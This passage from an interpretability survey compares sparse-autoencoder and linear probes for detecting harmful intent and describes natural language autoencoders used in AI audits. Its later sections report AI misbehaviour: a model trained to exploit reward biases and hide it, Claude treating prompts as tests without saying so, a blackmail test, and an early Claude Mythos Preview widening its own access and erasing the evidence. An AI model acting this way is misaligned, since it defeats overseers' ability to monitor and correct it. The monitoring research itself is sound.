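Such checks catch false suggestions but can't reveal concepts the SAE omitted. If real SAEs favour common features as strongly as those in the artificial test, the omitted concepts will mostly be rare ones. A developer auditing a language model can reasonably use an SAE to find problems that nobody anticipated, but can't treat a concept's absence from the dictionary as evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

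## Detecting harmful intent with sparse autoencoders and with probes

Developers can name in advance some of the concepts they want to monitor, such as harmful intent, which is present when a user asks a language model for help with something dangerous. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features could detect harmful intent. They reasoned that if SAEs were making models easier to understand, the SAEs should already help with some practical task.

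They expected SAE probes to have an advantage on prompts unlike those in training. An ordinary linear probe assigns a weight to every number in an activation, so it can pick up many small, accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, for concepts such as danger or violence, would have less opportunity to do so.

### The DeepMind experiment

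The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Smith and colleagues then made intent harder to guess from the wording. They combined some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also turned some dangerous-sounding requests into harmless exercises, such as counting the words in the text. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request was still labeled harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

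The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the validation set had 1,014 more of the same kind. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, as well as new jailbreaks and new harmless exercises.

The probes use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. A linear probe on these activations was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999.

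SAE features did worse. A single feature usually could not even separate the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features classified new prompts of the familiar kind almost perfectly, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite.

### Looking for the cause

The team first suspected the SAEs' training data, which contained ordinary text and no conversations with the model. They trained new SAEs on conversations and continued training existing ones on them. Both helped, but continued training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some of the features first, or adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

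They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, to find out whether the information was lost there.

| Input to the linear probe | AUC, familiar kind of prompt | AUC, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction, SAE tuned on conversations | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. This loss barely appeared on familiar prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. The information might instead survive in a form that the probe did not learn to use, because its training prompts contained easier cues. Training a probe on reconstructions of the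 unfamiliar prompts could distinguish these explanations.

The team also considered other causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or its features for misleading cues may be as good as its features for the real ones, so using few features gives no protection against the misleading ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes, and a better SAE would fix only some of them.

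SAEs did help the team clean the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training collections, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before the final comparison. This also stopped the linear probe from relying on them, so the SAEs contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

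Harmful intent might simply be an unlucky choice of concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline appeared on the front page. (Two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also co-authors of this study.)

To build an SAE probe, they first calculated how much each feature's average activation differed between the two classes:

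$$d_i = \left|\,\bar z_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{no}}\,\right| .$$

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on them. The alternatives were five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a developer who uses validation data to choose one method for each task, then applies that method to the test data. This avoids making SAEs look good by trying many of them and reporting the best test score. They measured whether the developer's test scores improved when SAE probes were among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the developer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

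SAE probes seemed more likely to help when the data were poor, so the study also covered four harder conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples labelled "yes" | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
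| Changed distribution | 8 tasks with translated or otherwise altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

(In the last two conditions, validation data would be misleading, so the comparison was between one SAE probe and logistic regression.)

A sensible feature can fail when a task is altered. For example, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature represented the English words, which is narrower than the concept its label suggests. Removing features that looked irrelevant improved performance on two altered tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the alterations had reduced it.

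Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why earlier work had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Their own probes used only the last token, and in that setting SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest value over the whole text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text.

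The one exception involved a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the panel's judgments more often than logistic regression did, probably because the feature had not been trained on the faulty labels. Over all sentences, the two were about equally accurate, and logistic regression could also find many of the mislabelled sentences.

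### Probes that detect the wrong thing

The near-perfect DeepMind probe is also atypical. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using Alpaca and one collection of harmful requests for each probe. Accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the same collections but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two other collections of harmful requests.

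One probe on Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified 99.4% of familiar prompts but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. These are accuracies, so they are not directly comparable with DeepMind's AUC. A probe that scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one has an AUC of 1, even if all the scores fall below its threshold for flagging a prompt. But a misplaced threshold can't fully explain this probe's failure, because it flagged 5.4% of the prompts in an unfamiliar harmless collection, a higher rate than for the harmful requests.

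Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. A request for instructions to make a weapon might become a request for instructions to make bread. They then had these harmless versions paraphrased. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes classified correctly, using requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

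| Language model | Original | Harmless version | Harmless version, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless versions, but far fewer once the sentence structure changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a running computer program. This is the same causal confusion as in the robot rewards that tracked the position of the arm. The probes were trained on labels to separate two collections, and they could do that using phrasing alone.

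When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes' training data are therefore a more likely cause of the failure than missing information. DeepMind's training set included dangerous-sounding text with a harmless purpose and had fewer formatting cues to the correct label, which made wording a less reliable shortcut. The two studies also used different models and layers, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Either way, a developer should expect a probe to detect whatever best separates its training examples, and build those examples accordingly.

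### What the comparison says about SAEs

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to DeepMind's interpretation of the results. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is a question about classifiers rather than about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts.

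Another participant suggested that an SAE might find the model's own notion of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the one in the labels. A fairer test would then be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. The model's notion is more useful for that purpose, but a developer who wants to catch dangerous users needs the human notion.

Marks would rather have people read descriptions of the features and remove the features that a classifier should not use. He and his colleagues had earlier used this method to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He hopes that similar methods could separate a model's report of what it thinks is true from its report of what a person would think is true, which is ARC's problem of telling the direct translator from the human simulator. But deleting gendered words later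 turned out to work well on the professions task too, and Marks says this has made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

### Finding out what people prefer

All these tests used concepts chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues recommend using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and preference data are better suited to that. Developers train chatbots on millions of choices between two responses without knowing exactly what they are rewarding.

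*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns each response into a vector, uses an SAE to break that vector into features people can interpret, and selects the features that predict which response people chose. The method also identifies which preferences a dataset can measure. For example, if the responses being compared never differ in humour, the choices between them can't show whether people like jokes.

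*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. The preferences also depended on who was choosing. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, whereas the annotators of two other datasets tended to reject them.

Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. An SAE trained without preference labels helped to expose this pattern. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. A model that learned unsafe preferences from the original votes would have been following its task-driven objective correctly, because the mistake was in the target.

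SAEs can also show how two versions of a model differ, including in ways that few people would have thought to train a probe for. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the larger of two versions of OLMo 2, an openly available language model, was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

### Describing activations in words

An SAE can only describe an activation as a combination of features from a fixed dictionary. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes it in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

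An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $t$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{NLA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t)\rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(h),$$

where $t \sim V(h)$ means that the verbalizer samples the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description, usually four or five short fragments, takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder.

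This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on Claude's summaries of text, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. Without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

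The descriptions helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious clue. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An ordinary probe could probably have detected "Russian", but only if someone had thought to look for it.

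The descriptions also showed signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test without saying so in its answer. This matters because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. The team sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

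Nobody can check these results against Claude's true beliefs, but they changed as expected when the team altered the conditions. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as did shifting Claude's activations away from a direction associated with being tested. The method still misses cases. On a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness than Claude's own words did. The team did not compare NLAs with linear probes, which it says might also detect this awareness.

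### An audit where SAEs did not help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on a model that other researchers had given a hidden aim. Those researchers had trained the model on invented documents about biases in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the common cause of its odd behaviour.

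Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the exploitation of known biases, which connected the model's behaviours.

The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because the NLA started as a copy of the model that had been trained on the invented documents, while an SAE starts without that information. Both tools were trained on general text that did not include those documents. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea connecting them. Agents that could search the text containing the invented documents did well without an NLA.

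### When better reconstruction makes descriptions less useful

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn by reconstruction, so they may also leave out information that matters to people. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

They first confirmed that the descriptions can reveal information that the model fails to report. Qwen had to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. (Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear as models improve.)

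They then followed the NLAs through 500 rounds of training. Every measure of usefulness improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the method Qwen used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so the verbalizer replaces them with others that contribute more. One way it can do this is by quoting the input. An NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

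More training did help with other information, such as a secret word the model had learned to conceal. A developer can't tell from the reconstruction error which kind of information is improving, so Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on many different auditing tasks.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a final 50 rounds of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which makes false claims easier to avoid.

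NLAs are also far too slow to check every token that a widely used model processes or generates, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, whereas a linear probe computes only a weighted sum.

### Changes in the laboratories' practice

After its experiment, DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of several negative results, both its own and other groups'. It planned to study models trained to be deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between models. It also saw many practical uses for linear probes as monitors that need little compute. The team kept SAEs as a tool for investigating unexpected behaviour. In December 2025, Nanda co-authored a toolkit for analysing data with SAEs, which fits the role in discovery that Peng and colleagues describe.

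Anthropic has made NLAs part of its audits. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases from 2026. In some of Claude Opus 4.8's training runs, the NLA descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to increase its own access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

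Anthropic's researchers treat such descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods, sometimes including SAEs. In one test, a faulty tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's description suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an analysis of SAE features supported this. Work on SAEs also continues, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant from its fellowship programme.
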